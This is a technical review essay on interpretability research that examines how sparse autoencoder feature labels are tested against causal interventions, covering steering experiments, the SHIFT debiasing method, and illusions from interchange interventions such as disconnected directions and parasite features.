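Let *m* measure how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is", with negative values meaning it prefers "is". Researchers run the model on "The teacher", replace one feature's value with its value on "The teachers", and record the change in *m*, which is called the feature's indirect effect. If the feature represents whether the subject is singular or plural, the replacement should increase *m*.

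An SAE can have tens of thousands of features at each place in the model, and running the model again for each would take too long. Marks and colleagues therefore estimated the effects by computing the slope of *m* with respect to every feature at once and multiplying each slope by the change in that feature's value. If *m* rises by 0.5 for each unit of activation, and the feature's value goes from 1 to 3, the estimated effect is 1. The estimate is poor if the slope changes between the two values, which happened mostly in the early layers. They corrected for this by averaging the slope over ten points in that range.

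The features with the largest estimated effects form a circuit. For sentences like "The girls that the teacher sees have", the researchers labelled a circuit of 86 units in Pythia-70M and one of 223 in Gemma-2-2B. Some of the units are SAE errors, which can't be labelled directly. Together, the labels describe a plausible procedure in which some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others mark where the clause about the teacher begins and ends, and others promote the matching verb form. The researchers kept these circuits small enough to label by hand, so each recovers only about 21% of the model's performance on the task. The labels may describe that part well, but most of the performance depends on units outside the circuit.

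Starting from effects ensures that every labelled feature has some influence on the behaviour, which ordinary labelling does not, but the label can still be wrong. For instance, if a feature in the circuit responds to any word ending in "s", it will raise *m* on "The teachers", and someone reading its examples might call it "plural nouns".

### Letting people decide which features to remove

Marks and colleagues then tested whether such labels are good enough to act on. Their method, SHIFT, repairs a classifier that has learned to rely on the wrong information:

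1. Find the circuit of features behind the classifier's correct answers.
2. Have a person inspect each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same data with those features still removed.

Researchers trained classifiers on the activations of Pythia-70M or Gemma-2-2B to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier could get every answer right by detecting gender. The researchers then tested the classifiers on biographies of equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

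For each feature in the circuit, a person looked at its top-activating examples and at the words it directly promoted. They judged 55 of 67 features in Pythia and 43 of 46 in Gemma to be irrelevant, for example because a feature promoted words associated with women. The results, in percent, were:

| Classifier | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
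|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

The "gender" columns show how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender rather than their profession, so 50% means it ignores gender. "Worst group" is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups. With retraining, SHIFT did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, although it used no biographies of male nurses or female professors.

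It is less clear how much the human judgements contributed. Removing random features had no effect, but most of those features probably played no part in the classifier. People removed 43 of the 46 features in Gemma's circuit, so their judgements made a difference only through the three they kept. A better comparison for Gemma would be to remove 43 of the 46 at random, retrain the classifier and check whether it did any worse.

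Another comparison also supports the human judgements, since people reading examples chose features about as well as a method with access to the missing labels. For that method, the researchers used the balanced data to find the features in the circuit that contributed most to detecting gender, and removed as many of these as people had chosen. In Pythia, this matched the human choice's 88.5% accuracy on profession, but reached only 62.9% on the worst group, compared with 76.0% for the human choice. In Gemma, the method did slightly better than the human choice on both measures.

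The judgements were also coarse. Deciding that a feature has more to do with gender than with nursing doesn't require an exact label. For example, a feature labelled "she" would be removed whether it responded to the pronoun or to women's names. Marks and colleagues note that labels may vary between annotators and with the task.

### Editing one name in a sentence

To write exact labels, researchers need a task in which they know what the model has to keep track of. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) uses one that other researchers had already studied closely in GPT-2 Small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary". Three facts describe each sentence: the name of the recipient (Mary), the name that appears twice (John), and which of them comes first.

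The researchers began by building their own directions for these facts. To get one for "the recipient is Mary", they averaged the activations over sentences in which that is true and subtracted the average over all sentences:

$$\mathbf{u}_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{a} \mid \text{recipient} = \text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{a}]$$

Subtracting this direction and adding the one for "Anna" should make the model treat Anna as the recipient. These directions have correct labels by construction, so we can judge SAE features against them. The test has four parts.

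To test **sufficiency**, the researchers replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measure how much of the model's preference for the right name remains. If most of it remains, the features together contain enough information for the task.

The necessity test removes the SAE's reconstruction and keeps only the average activation and the SAE's error. If the model can still do the task, the SAE has missed something the model uses.

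The editing test removes one SAE feature from the activation and adds one from a sentence with a different name. It then checks whether the model predicts the same word as it does with the whole activation from that sentence swapped in. It also measures how much of the activation the edit replaces, because an SAE could have one feature for each complete combination of names and order. Swapping such a feature would change the answer even though the feature doesn't represent the recipient separately from everything else.

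**Agreement with labels.** This test repeats the editing, but with features chosen by how well their activity matches a label such as "the recipient is Mary". If the label describes what the features do, this should work as well as choosing the features that bring the activation closest to the desired one.

GPT-2 Small has backup components that take over when researchers disable the usual ones. Makelov and colleagues therefore intervened on whole groups of attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) instead of single heads.

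Standard SAEs trained on sentences from the task did well on sufficiency and necessity but poorly on editing. Two newer designs, Gated and TopK, edited nearly as well as the researchers' own directions, especially when the researchers chose features without using the labels. So the labels often picked out features with the right effect, but relying on them gave the researchers less control. For comparison, the researchers also froze an SAE's directions at their random starting values, and its edits were significantly worse. This fits with Korznikov and colleagues' later result for frozen decoders.

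A second task was a clearer success. In sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to the year 17", the model should complete the second year so that it is later than the first. In 90% of cases, swapping just two SAE features at each of seven attention heads gave the same prediction as swapping the full activations. Without any intervention, the predictions matched in 38% of cases.

These SAEs had an advantage, however, because they were trained on little except sentences from the task. People usually label SAEs trained on general text, and in the experiment with names, SAEs of that kind did worse on sufficiency, necessity and editing. In a third task, with a small model trained on children's stories, Makelov and colleagues used TopK SAEs trained on the model's full training data. Changing as many as eight features did not recover the full effect of the researchers' own directions.

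They also found a reason an accurate SAE feature might fail when tested alone. In one attention head, the SAEs split a simple fact, which name comes first, into ten or more features, each active on a small set of sentences with no obvious theme. Ablating one of these features would affect only a few sentences, and no single feature would fit the label "the recipient comes first", even though together they might carry exactly that information.

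### Scoring labels by what the model writes

Experiments like these require a separate task for each concept, which is impractical for millions of features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) proposes an automated alternative called intervention scoring, which treats a label as a description of what the feature makes the model write.

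For each of a set of prompts, the model writes one continuation normally and one with the intervention. A second language model, the scorer, reads each continuation and calculates how probable the label is as a description. The score is the average difference between the two log probabilities:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i}\big[\log p(z \mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[\log p(z \mid g)\big]\Big]$$

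Here *x* is a prompt, *z* is the label, *i* is text the model writes with the intervention, and *g* is text it writes without it. Suppose raising feature 2,071 makes the model write about stranded passengers. The scorer might give "train delays" a log probability of −14 after that text and −20 after the normal text. The score would be 6, meaning the intervention made the label about 400 times more probable. If the feature were active on text about late trains but had no effect on the model's writing, its score would be close to zero.

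A strong enough intervention makes almost any feature look interpretable, because the model then repeats the same few words. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare scores only between interventions of equal strength. They measure strength by how much the model's next-token probabilities change on average.

Their method is most useful for features whose effects are easier to describe than their causes. One feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words associated with reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple theme, except that a word about reputation is likely to come next, and its label scored only 0.6 on detection. A labeller can describe the effect of such a feature just by noticing the words the model writes, but to describe its inputs, they would have to work out how the model predicts that a word about reputation is coming.

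A high intervention score doesn't show that a label is specific. Text about stranded passengers would also make the label "travel" more probable, so the score is most informative for comparing several labels for the same feature. The score also doesn't show when the feature activates without intervention. Someone who sees the label "reputation" in a database and concludes that the input was about reputation is relying on a claim that intervention scoring doesn't test.

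## When a feature's activation and its effect disagree

A feature's label, the texts that activate it and its effect on the output can each disagree with the other two. If only the label is wrong, rewriting it can fix the mismatch, but if the activating texts and the effect point to different concepts, there may be no single label that fits both.

Ronge and colleagues found examples of both problems when they tried to reproduce Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet. They tested two of Anthropic's claims, that SAEs produce interpretable features and that people can steer a model with them. They had no access to Claude's internals, so they used Llama 3.1 8B and a public set of 32 SAEs, one for each layer, with about 32,000 features each. A language model, o4-mini, had written the labels. The researchers recorded each feature's activation on short texts, then steered the model with that feature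 and compared its continuation of a prompt with the one it wrote without steering.

### Coffee, coffins and pigeons

Anthropic's basic results held up. Feature 9463 in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Amplifying it changed the model's continuation of "My favorite drink is" from cocktails to black coffee. Three more abstract features also behaved as their labels suggested, including one for regret and sadness that turned a cheerful text about summer into a complaint about beaches.

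Feature 30028 in layer 29 is labeled "references to coffee", but it was active on the letters "coff" in both "coffeeshop" and "coffins". When the researchers turned it down and had the model continue a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature's activation and effect both follow the letters "coff", so the label is wrong and should describe those letters.

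The choice of prompt mattered a great deal. Turning the same feature up on "My favorite drink is" eventually made the model write about coffee. That result fits both the label and the "coff" description, because coffee is the obvious drink that starts with "coff". The same problem arises with a feature labelled as responding to "Morocco", which was also active on "morsel" and "morals". Turning it up made the model name Morocco instead of Algeria as a North African country, but also made it repeat "morning" when describing someone's day.

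Feature 16371 in layer 18 is labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics". The paper's only example of text that activates it, "Racing Pigeon", fits the label. But when the model had to name a bird, turning the feature up to 2, 5 or 10 changed its choice from the hummingbird to the American robin, rather than to a pigeon.

Ronge and colleagues describe the model's further details as correct for American robins, but at strength 10 the output describes a bird that is 57 cm long, weighs 465 g and has a record speed of 140 mph. A real American robin is about 25 cm long and weighs less than 100 g. At strength 5, the output also includes the bird's ability to fly long distances. Perhaps the feature is more about flight than pigeons, in which case its effect fits the second half of the label. A prompt that doesn't mention birds would test this better, because any reference to flight would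 then be less likely to come from the prompt.

In other cases, the label fits the effect but not the strongest activation. Feature 21737 in layer 20 has the label "phrases related to weight loss and body shaping techniques". Its highest activation by far is on the marker that opens every text, whatever its subject. Yet turning the feature down changed the goal for the year in the model's output from getting back in shape to reading 50 books.

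### Three features with the same label

The label "references to coffee" also belongs to a feature in layer 6 and another in layer 19. The researchers turned up all three on "My favorite drink is", which the model normally continues with margaritas and mojitos:

| Strength | Layer 6 | Layer 19 | Layer 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cocktails, then coffee drinks | Cocktails | Cocktails |
| 5 | "Coffee" over and over, without grammar | Fluent text about coffee | Cocktails |
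| 10 | A broken list of coffee words | Fluent text about coffee | Fluent text about coffee |
| 30 | Mostly fragments of words | "Shop", "grounds", "beans" and "break" over and over | Mostly fluent text about coffee |

Ronge and colleagues conclude that features with the same description can behave differently, but part of the difference may only be scale. All three coffee features make the model write about coffee when steered at some strength. Ronge and colleagues report that coffee features' activations grow in later layers, so the same steering strength is probably a much larger disturbance in layer 6 than in layer 29. This is why Paulo and colleagues compared only interventions that changed the model's predictions by equal amounts.

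The repeated words in layer 19, however, suggest a difference in kind. "Shop", "grounds", "beans" and "break" all often follow "coffee", and at higher strengths the model added "table". At strength 20, the model described its favourite drink as "a cup of black, with a bit of cream", leaving out the word "coffee". The feature may be active on the word "coffee" while making the words that usually follow it more likely. This would need checking at normal strengths.

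The researchers found that steering generally worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to produce chaotic output, and in late layers it had little effect. Small changes in strength could also matter. When they turned up a feature for the effects of coffee on health, the model's stated favourite drink was coffee at strength 5 and hot tea at 6, and its grammar was breaking down by strength 8. A tennis feature changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer at strength 1, and to tennis only at 2.

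These comparisons use single 70-token continuations, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The paper includes two different unsteered continuations of "My favorite drink is", one about mojito recipes and one about memories of drinking mojitos, even though the researchers fixed the random seed. Any slight disturbance might therefore switch the model's output from baseball to soccer. Generating a hundred continuations at each strength and counting the mentions of tennis would show whether the feature has a consistent effect.

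Activation can also depend on context. A layer 18 feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on the word "coffee" alone. It was active after "cup of" and "drank", even when the next word was "poison". Turning the feature up led the model to output "a glass of cold water" as its favourite drink at strength 5 and a glass of wine at strength 10. "Something that someone drinks" would describe both the activation and the effect better than the original label.

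That feature is one of five in layer 18 whose labels mention coffee or coffee culture. To test whether the labels distinguish these features, the researchers wrote ten phrases to fit each label, such as "Coffeehouse playlist" and "Espresso diplomacy". After they adjusted for each feature's usual range, the feature with the matching label was the most active on only two of the five sets.

### How much this says about Claude

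Ronge and colleagues assume that different models learn similar features, so their results on Llama should at least be indicative of Claude. The assumption is common in the field, but the two set-ups differ in ways that could affect the results. Anthropic used much larger SAEs and found that these split broad features into narrower ones. A single San Francisco feature in an SAE with 1 million features became eleven in one with 34 million. One of the mislabelled Llama features responds to "exposure" to hazards, exposure to new ideas and exposure in photography, and a larger SAE might have separated these meanings.

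The strengths are also hard to compare. When Anthropic steered a "transit infrastructure" feature at 5, it set the feature to five times its highest recorded activation. The settings listed for the Llama experiments instead describe the strength as a multiple of the feature's direction, regardless of its usual range. (The main text describes it differently, as a multiple of the feature's current activation, but that would leave an inactive feature unchanged.)

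The researchers presented selected examples and did not estimate how common each problem is, so the examples can't show how many of Claude's labels are wrong. They reasonably argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern if people want to rely on steering for safety.

A 2024 steering study by Anthropic gives more direct evidence about Claude. Durmus and her co-authors steered 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet, partly to check whether the features' labels were right. Turning up the "Neutrality and impartiality" feature lowered the model's score on a test of social bias, as the label suggests. But the researchers warned that labels about discrimination do not reliably predict which way the output will shift. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee et al., 2026) cites the study as evidence that steering can have effects that a feature's activating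 texts do not predict.

Durmus and her co-authors found a range of steering strengths, from −5 to 5, that barely affected the model's score on a general knowledge exam, and they called it the sweet spot. Ronge and colleagues object that exam scores don't show whether a feature had its intended effect. The scores would also stay the same if steering did almost nothing.

### Describing and choosing features by their effects

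One proposed fix is to label a feature by its effect on the output, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025). But these labels also depend on the prompts, so a labeller who saw feature 30028 steered only on questions about drinks would still call it "coffee".

Another repair is to keep the labels but choose more carefully which features to steer, as Arad, Mueller and Belinkov propose in *SAEs Are Good for Steering, If You Select the Right Features* (2025). According to Hoang and colleagues, the paper distinguishes input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which affect the output in ways people can understand. It also introduces an output score, which later researchers have used to estimate how well a feature will steer.

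This bears on a much-cited result against SAEs. *AxBench* (2025) is a benchmark that compares ways of making a model work a given concept into its answers. According to Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, it found that SAEs did worse than simple baselines and that just prompting the model to include the concept worked best. A language model judges each answer and gives 0, 1 or 2 points for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

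$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{\text{fluency}} + \frac{1}{\text{instruction}} + \frac{1}{\text{concept}}}$$

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5. If any of the three is 0, the whole answer scores 0.

For SAEs, the concept comes from the feature's label, so the benchmark tests the feature and its label together. If a feature labelled "coffee" reliably made the model write about coffins, the score would be 0 even if the answers were fluent and helpful. A low average score may therefore mean that the features steer badly, the labels are wrong, or both.

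Jørgensen and Hansen tried to give features better labels. They ran Google's Gemma-2-9B on posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and used that share to predict the post's tags. They scored each pairing of a feature and a tag with a version of F1 that doesn't depend on how common the tag is. After dropping rare tags and features with low output scores, they kept the 50 best pairs for each site.

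They then steered each feature towards its new label on 20 instructions. On several of the sites, the features did about as well as LoRA did in *AxBench*. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. The features still did worse than prompting overall, but most of the gap to prompting disappeared on the points for including the concept.

Leaving out the output score, the only part of the procedure that measures effects, made the results only modestly worse, so most of the new labels' success came from activations. Jørgensen and Hansen found this surprising, since a feature that predicts a topic well doesn't necessarily cause the model to write about it. The result suggests that activation and effect often agree when a feature closely matches a clear topic.

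However, the sample favours that conclusion. The researchers kept only the best 50 pairs per site, from SAEs with about 131,000 features each. Their labels were also simpler than the automated ones, which improved prompting as well. They chose a separate strength for each feature, whereas they report that *AxBench* used one strength for all features. These changes make it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from correcting labels. In one check, features selected by the new procedure steered better than random ones even with their original automated labels, so choosing different features explains some of the improvement.

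The judge is another source of error. Jørgensen and Hansen saw several answers get 0 for including the concept even though their topic was close to the label or matched it exactly. The steering scores of some features may therefore be too low.

### Effects that change from prompt to prompt

An output label assumes that a feature has roughly the same effect each time. Hoang and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-2B with three types of SAE. For each feature, they took up to 64 prompts on which it was active, removed it and recorded the change in the model's logits. (Logits are the scores that a model gives every possible next token before turning them into probabilities.) If Δ<sub>i</sub> is the list of changes on prompt *i*, the consistency of the feature's effect over *n* prompts is

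$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k}\frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_k}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_k\rVert}$$

*C* is the average cosine similarity between a feature's effects on two different prompts. If removing a feature always lowers the score of "France" and changes nothing else, *C* is 1. If a feature instead helps the model copy a word from earlier in the prompt, removing the feature might lower only the score of "apple" on one prompt and only the score of "car" on another. These changes are perpendicular, so *C* is 0, even though the feature does the same job both times.

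Hoang and colleagues call features of the first kind value-like, because they carry fixed information, and features of the second kind pointer-like, because they act on whatever the prompt supplies. To find pointer-like candidates, they used four tasks, such as copying a word or translating one in the format of earlier examples. They selected features that were active on at least 90% of the examples and met a similar requirement across different prompts.

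Removing these features together often hurt the model's performance. In one task, the prompt pairs groups of words with an answer, and the model has to spot which group appears later. Removing nine features from one SAE cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average.

But hardly any of the 239 pointer-like candidates selected across the tasks and SAEs had a consistent effect. Three pushed the logits in one steady direction, and three more had effects confined to a few directions. The effects of the other 233 were diffuse or fitted none of the patterns in the analysis.

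The value-like candidates came from a task in which swapping features should change the country a city belongs to without changing its language or continent. Of the 10,632 features with enough data, only 25 had effects in one steady direction. Depending on the SAE, 14% to 36% had some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions. A feature for France might lower "France" after one prompt and "French" after another.

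These counts probably understate how often an output label would be useful. The measure covers every token in the vocabulary, so a feature could reliably lower "France" and still get a low *C* if its many small effects on other tokens varied. The value-like group is also very broad. For one SAE it contained 12,900 features, about a fifth of the total, and it's unlikely that all of them represent countries.

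The result for copying is harder to dismiss, because the correct word changes with every prompt. A list of the words that the feature promotes would have no theme, and a judge comparing steered texts might decide that the feature has no describable effect. Its output label would have to be a rule, such as "raises the probability of the word that followed this phrase the last time it appeared".

### One label or two

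Freiesleben's definition, which Ronge and colleagues adopt, requires both the activation and the effect to match the concept. A feature labelled "coffee" that matches on only one of them does not represent coffee, so a mismatch counts against the label. The "coff" feature supports this view, since one narrower description fits both sides fairly well. (Even there the match is imperfect. Llama treats "coffee" as a single token, and the feature was inactive on it in a passage about a café, yet turning the feature up made the model write "coffee".)

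The alternative is to give a feature one label for its inputs and another for its effects. A part in the middle of a computation often responds to one thing and causes another. The sensor in a thermostat responds to cold and turns on the heating, so "cold" and "heat" are both correct labels. The coffee feature in layer 19 may be similar, responding to the word "coffee" and promoting "shop", "beans" or "table". If so, a single label would lose information.

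Ronge and colleagues would prioritize a feature's effects over what activates it. They compare this to drug approval, where regulators require evidence of what a drug does to patients but not a full account of how it works. That is the right priority for steering, but someone who watches a model's features to detect certain kinds of input needs to know what activates those features.

Allowing separate labels for a feature's input and its effect also makes it easier to explain away a failure. "Pigeons" as the input and "American robins" as the effect would be a valid pair, so the steering result would no longer count as evidence against the "pigeons" label. Each label therefore needs its own test, on prompts not used to write it. For the pigeon feature, one test would measure its activation on other birds, aircraft and kites, and the other would turn it up on prompts about unrelated subjects.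 If "flight" predicted both sets of results, one label would be enough.

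## How causal experiments can mislead

An intervention on a feature can produce the result its label predicts even though the model never uses the feature that way. Removing a feature can also change nothing even though the model does use it. Both errors come from how the edit works, so repeating the experiment on more prompts does not expose them.

### A patch that creates its own effect

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found that an interchange intervention can succeed in a misleading way. For example, suppose one part of a model holds two numbers. The first is 1 if the text reports a late train and −1 if it doesn't, but nothing later in the model depends on it. Raising the second number would make the word "delayed" more likely, but that number is 0 on every text. The model therefore never uses this part to write about late trains.

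A researcher now swaps in values from a source text about a late train, (1, 0), while the model processes a base text about something else, (−1, 0). Swapping along a direction **v** of length one gives

$$\mathbf{b}' = \mathbf{b} + (\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{v} - \mathbf{b}\cdot\mathbf{v})\,\mathbf{v}$$

where **s** is the source activation and **b** the base activation. Along the diagonal, **v** = (1, 1)/√2, the source has the value 1/√2 and the base has −1/√2. The difference is √2, and √2 times **v** is (1, 1). Adding this to (−1, 0) gives (0, 1).

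| What the researcher swaps | Result | Does the output change? |
|---|---|---|
| The first number | (1, 0) | No |
| The second number | (−1, 0) | No |
| Both numbers | (1, 0) | No |
| The value along the diagonal | (0, 1) | Yes |

Patching along the diagonal changes the second number by half the difference in the first. This makes "delayed" more likely, as we would expect from the label "late trains", but through a pathway that no ordinary text activates. Makelov and colleagues call the first number's direction "disconnected" and the second's "dormant".

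In a real model, the information usually also travels by another route. The paper's example is a network that copies its input *x*. Its three hidden units have the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. Because the second unit is always 0, the output normally depends only on the third. Now suppose the input is 1, and we replace the component along the diagonal of the first two units with the component from an input of 5. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping the third unit instead gives exactly the same output, and this holds for every pair of inputs, so the two directions can't be distinguished by measuring outputs alone.

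### The same thing in GPT-2

To test whether this happens in a language model, Makelov and colleagues used the task with Mary and John described earlier, in which GPT-2 Small has to keep track of which name came first. They searched for a direction that encodes this order using distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until swapping values along it produces the desired outputs. They ran the search in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its result, and in an MLP layer that earlier work had found to contribute very little to the task.

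The MLP layer probably contains disconnected directions because it computes 3,072 neuron activations and then combines them into 768 numbers. This step discards at least 2,304 dimensions, so a change along any of them has no effect. The researchers could therefore remove the disconnected part of the direction they had found and repeat the swap. For the residual stream, they kept only the part that could reach three attention heads known to copy the right name.

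| What they swapped | Fall in the preference for the right name | How often the wrong name won |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

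A fall of 100% means the model has no preference left, and a larger fall means it prefers the wrong name. In the residual stream, all three swaps had a large effect. In the MLP layer, the effect mostly depended on a part of the direction that can't influence anything by itself, and swapping the whole layer slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. The two parts of the MLP direction also had similar lengths, 0.65 and 0.75, so the direction was close to a diagonal between them.

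Makelov and colleagues then replaced the layer's weights with random numbers, searched again, and found a direction with an even stronger effect. A random layer has learned nothing about names, so the effect must come from information that arrives from earlier layers and from the search's freedom to choose a direction. The researchers expect to find such a direction in every MLP layer between two parts of a model that pass information through the residual stream.

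The same geometry affects attempts to edit facts. The ROME method changes the weights of one MLP layer to make a model give a new answer, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Earlier researchers had noticed that ROME works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely imitated ROME's edits with an intervention on a single direction. Once they removed the disconnected part, the edits almost completely failed, scoring below 0.001 on a scale where 1 means the model is certain of the new answer. A successful edit therefore doesn't show where the model stores the fact, though this may not matter to someone who only wants to change the answer.

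### Whether this is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They hold that these directions are normal in networks that spread information over many neurons, and that a good method should find them. Real inputs produce activations that vary in many ways, including along directions that don't affect the next step, and a genuine representation may lie partly along those directions.

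Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions rejects good directions. They apply it to the third unit of the copying network, (0, 0, 1), which both sides accept as genuine. Part of that direction is also disconnected from the output, because the pattern (0, −0.4, 0.8) adds 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0 to it. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they swap along this remainder, from an input of 5 into an input of 1, the output is only 1.8.

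This counterexample depends on the length of the remainder. The vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a squared length of 0.2, so a swap that uses it without rescaling carries over only a fifth of the difference. Makelov and colleagues define their test as a swap along the whole line containing the remainder, which is the same as rescaling the remainder to length one. The output is then 5, and the third unit passes. According to the reply, rescaling should make the loss larger, but in this network it removes the loss. The misleading diagonal also passes, because its remainder lies on the same line. The copying network is too small for the test to separate good directions from bad ones. The test works on the two-number example above, where removing the disconnected part of the diagonal leaves only the dormant number, and swapping that number has no effect.

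The reply's criticisms of the experiments are stronger. In the factual recall experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. That shows only that some direction makes the model return the source's answer, which is not surprising. In the names experiment, the wrong name became more likely than the right one in just 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues consider a failure to find anything. They add that the other measure, the fall in the model's preference for the right name, can show a large effect when nothing important has happened. If the swap lowered the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference would have fallen by about 50%.

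GPT-2's initial preference was about 33 to 1. A 46.7% fall in the logit difference reduces it to roughly 6.5 to 1, which is a real change but not enough to alter the answer. The researchers also tested the name directions on sentences with new names, objects and wording, so overfitting is an unlikely explanation for this result.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they got nearly the same results, with the expected answer in about 70% of cases in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. Both groups conclude that the MLP layer has little to do with the task, but they disagree about what a high score would have meant. In the copying network, the diagonal gets a perfect score, and Wu and colleagues accept it as one of two ways the network copies its input, much as *x* − *x* + *x* contains *x* more than once. On this reading, both diagonals in the two-number example, (1, 1) and (1,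 −1), track late trains, and their effects always cancel out. Makelov and colleagues admit that this is possible, but they think it unlikely that so many layers contain strong features that cancel almost perfectly.

The choice between these readings matters less for testing a label than it may seem. If two effects always cancel, the part as a whole contributes nothing on ordinary text, and a claim that the model relies on it is still wrong. Makelov and colleagues showed that a successful swap can't rule this out. But a disconnected part doesn't prove that a direction is spurious, because Wu and colleagues found that genuine directions can have one too. Swapping the whole component gives evidence that doesn't depend on either view. Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, where no earlier part of the model can bypass the swap.

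### Parasite features

The dormant number in the example never changes on ordinary text, so a check for unusual activations might catch the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the problem that such a check could miss. A parasite feature joins two directions that the model may use for unrelated purposes. One separates inputs, for example by whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman. The other steers the output, for example towards a singular or a plural verb. If a search links the two, English verbs can appear to agree with the subject's gender.

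The researchers allow the search to read along one pattern, **r**, and write along another, **w**:

$$\mathbf{b}' = \mathbf{b} + \big(\mathbf{r}\cdot(\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{b})\big)\,\mathbf{w}$$

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is about −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and the second makes the verb plural when it is positive. "The man" and "The woman" are both singular, so let the second number be −4 for each. Now swap the value from "woman" into "man", reading along (1, 0) and writing along (1, 3). The two values read along (1, 0) differ by 2, so the swap adds 2 × (1, 3) to (−1, −4). The result is (1, 2), and because the second number is now positive, the model writes "are" after "The man".

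The factor has to be large enough to move the second number past zero, which here takes more than 2, and small enough that swaps within one gender leave the verb unchanged. If two feminine subjects have the values 1.0 and 1.1, swapping one into the other moves the second number by only 0.3, and the verb stays singular. Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable factor exists whenever the two groups are far enough apart compared with the variation inside each. An ordinary swap reads and writes along the same direction and can transfer at most half of the difference between the groups, so here it could move the second number only from −4 to −3, which is too little to change the verb. The paper proves a similar theorem for ordinary swaps, but under stricter conditions.

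An SAE feature also reads along one direction, in the encoder, and writes along another, in the decoder. Sutter and colleagues speculate that an SAE could likewise join two unrelated directions in one feature, but they did not test this.

They tested the gender task on Pythia-1B, training on 400 pairs of sentences and testing on another 50. Searches that used separate patterns for reading and writing made gender control the verb far more strongly than ordinary searches did. Results varied in other models. In Qwen2-1.5B, the freer search shifted the odds between singular and plural by a factor of about 17 at its best layer, compared with 8 for an ordinary search. In GPT-2 Medium, the ordinary search did as well as the freer one, with a factor of about 12. Using only ordinary searches may therefore not be enough to keep researchers from being misled.

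Nobody would propose that verbs agree with gender, so this parasite does no harm. The second task is more worrying because a published benchmark had proposed its feature as plausible. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might store a signal that the ones digits have produced a carry. Adding 18 and 11 produces no carry, so if researchers swap the signal from that sum into 27 + 64, the answer should fall from 91 to 81. Ordinary searches had failed to find this signal, but the freer search, which trained on 34,400 pairs, found a direction that worked well in the best layers.

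Sutter and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the model uses this direction to carry:

- **Absurd targets work too.** They trained the search to make the same carry signal shift the answer by some other number, from 1 to 9. It succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every number, although adding 7 whenever the ones digits carry is not a step in any sensible method of addition.
- **The prompts are in the wrong places.** The researchers moved prompts to points all over the plane that the search had found, and recorded the answers. Sums with and without a carry both lay in a region where the answer stayed the same. The regions where it rose or fell by 10 lay in a perpendicular direction. For ordinary agreement between "key" and "is", by contrast, singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions for singular and plural verbs.
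- **Removing the plane does little.** Accuracy on two-digit addition was 98.8% without it and 99.1% normally.

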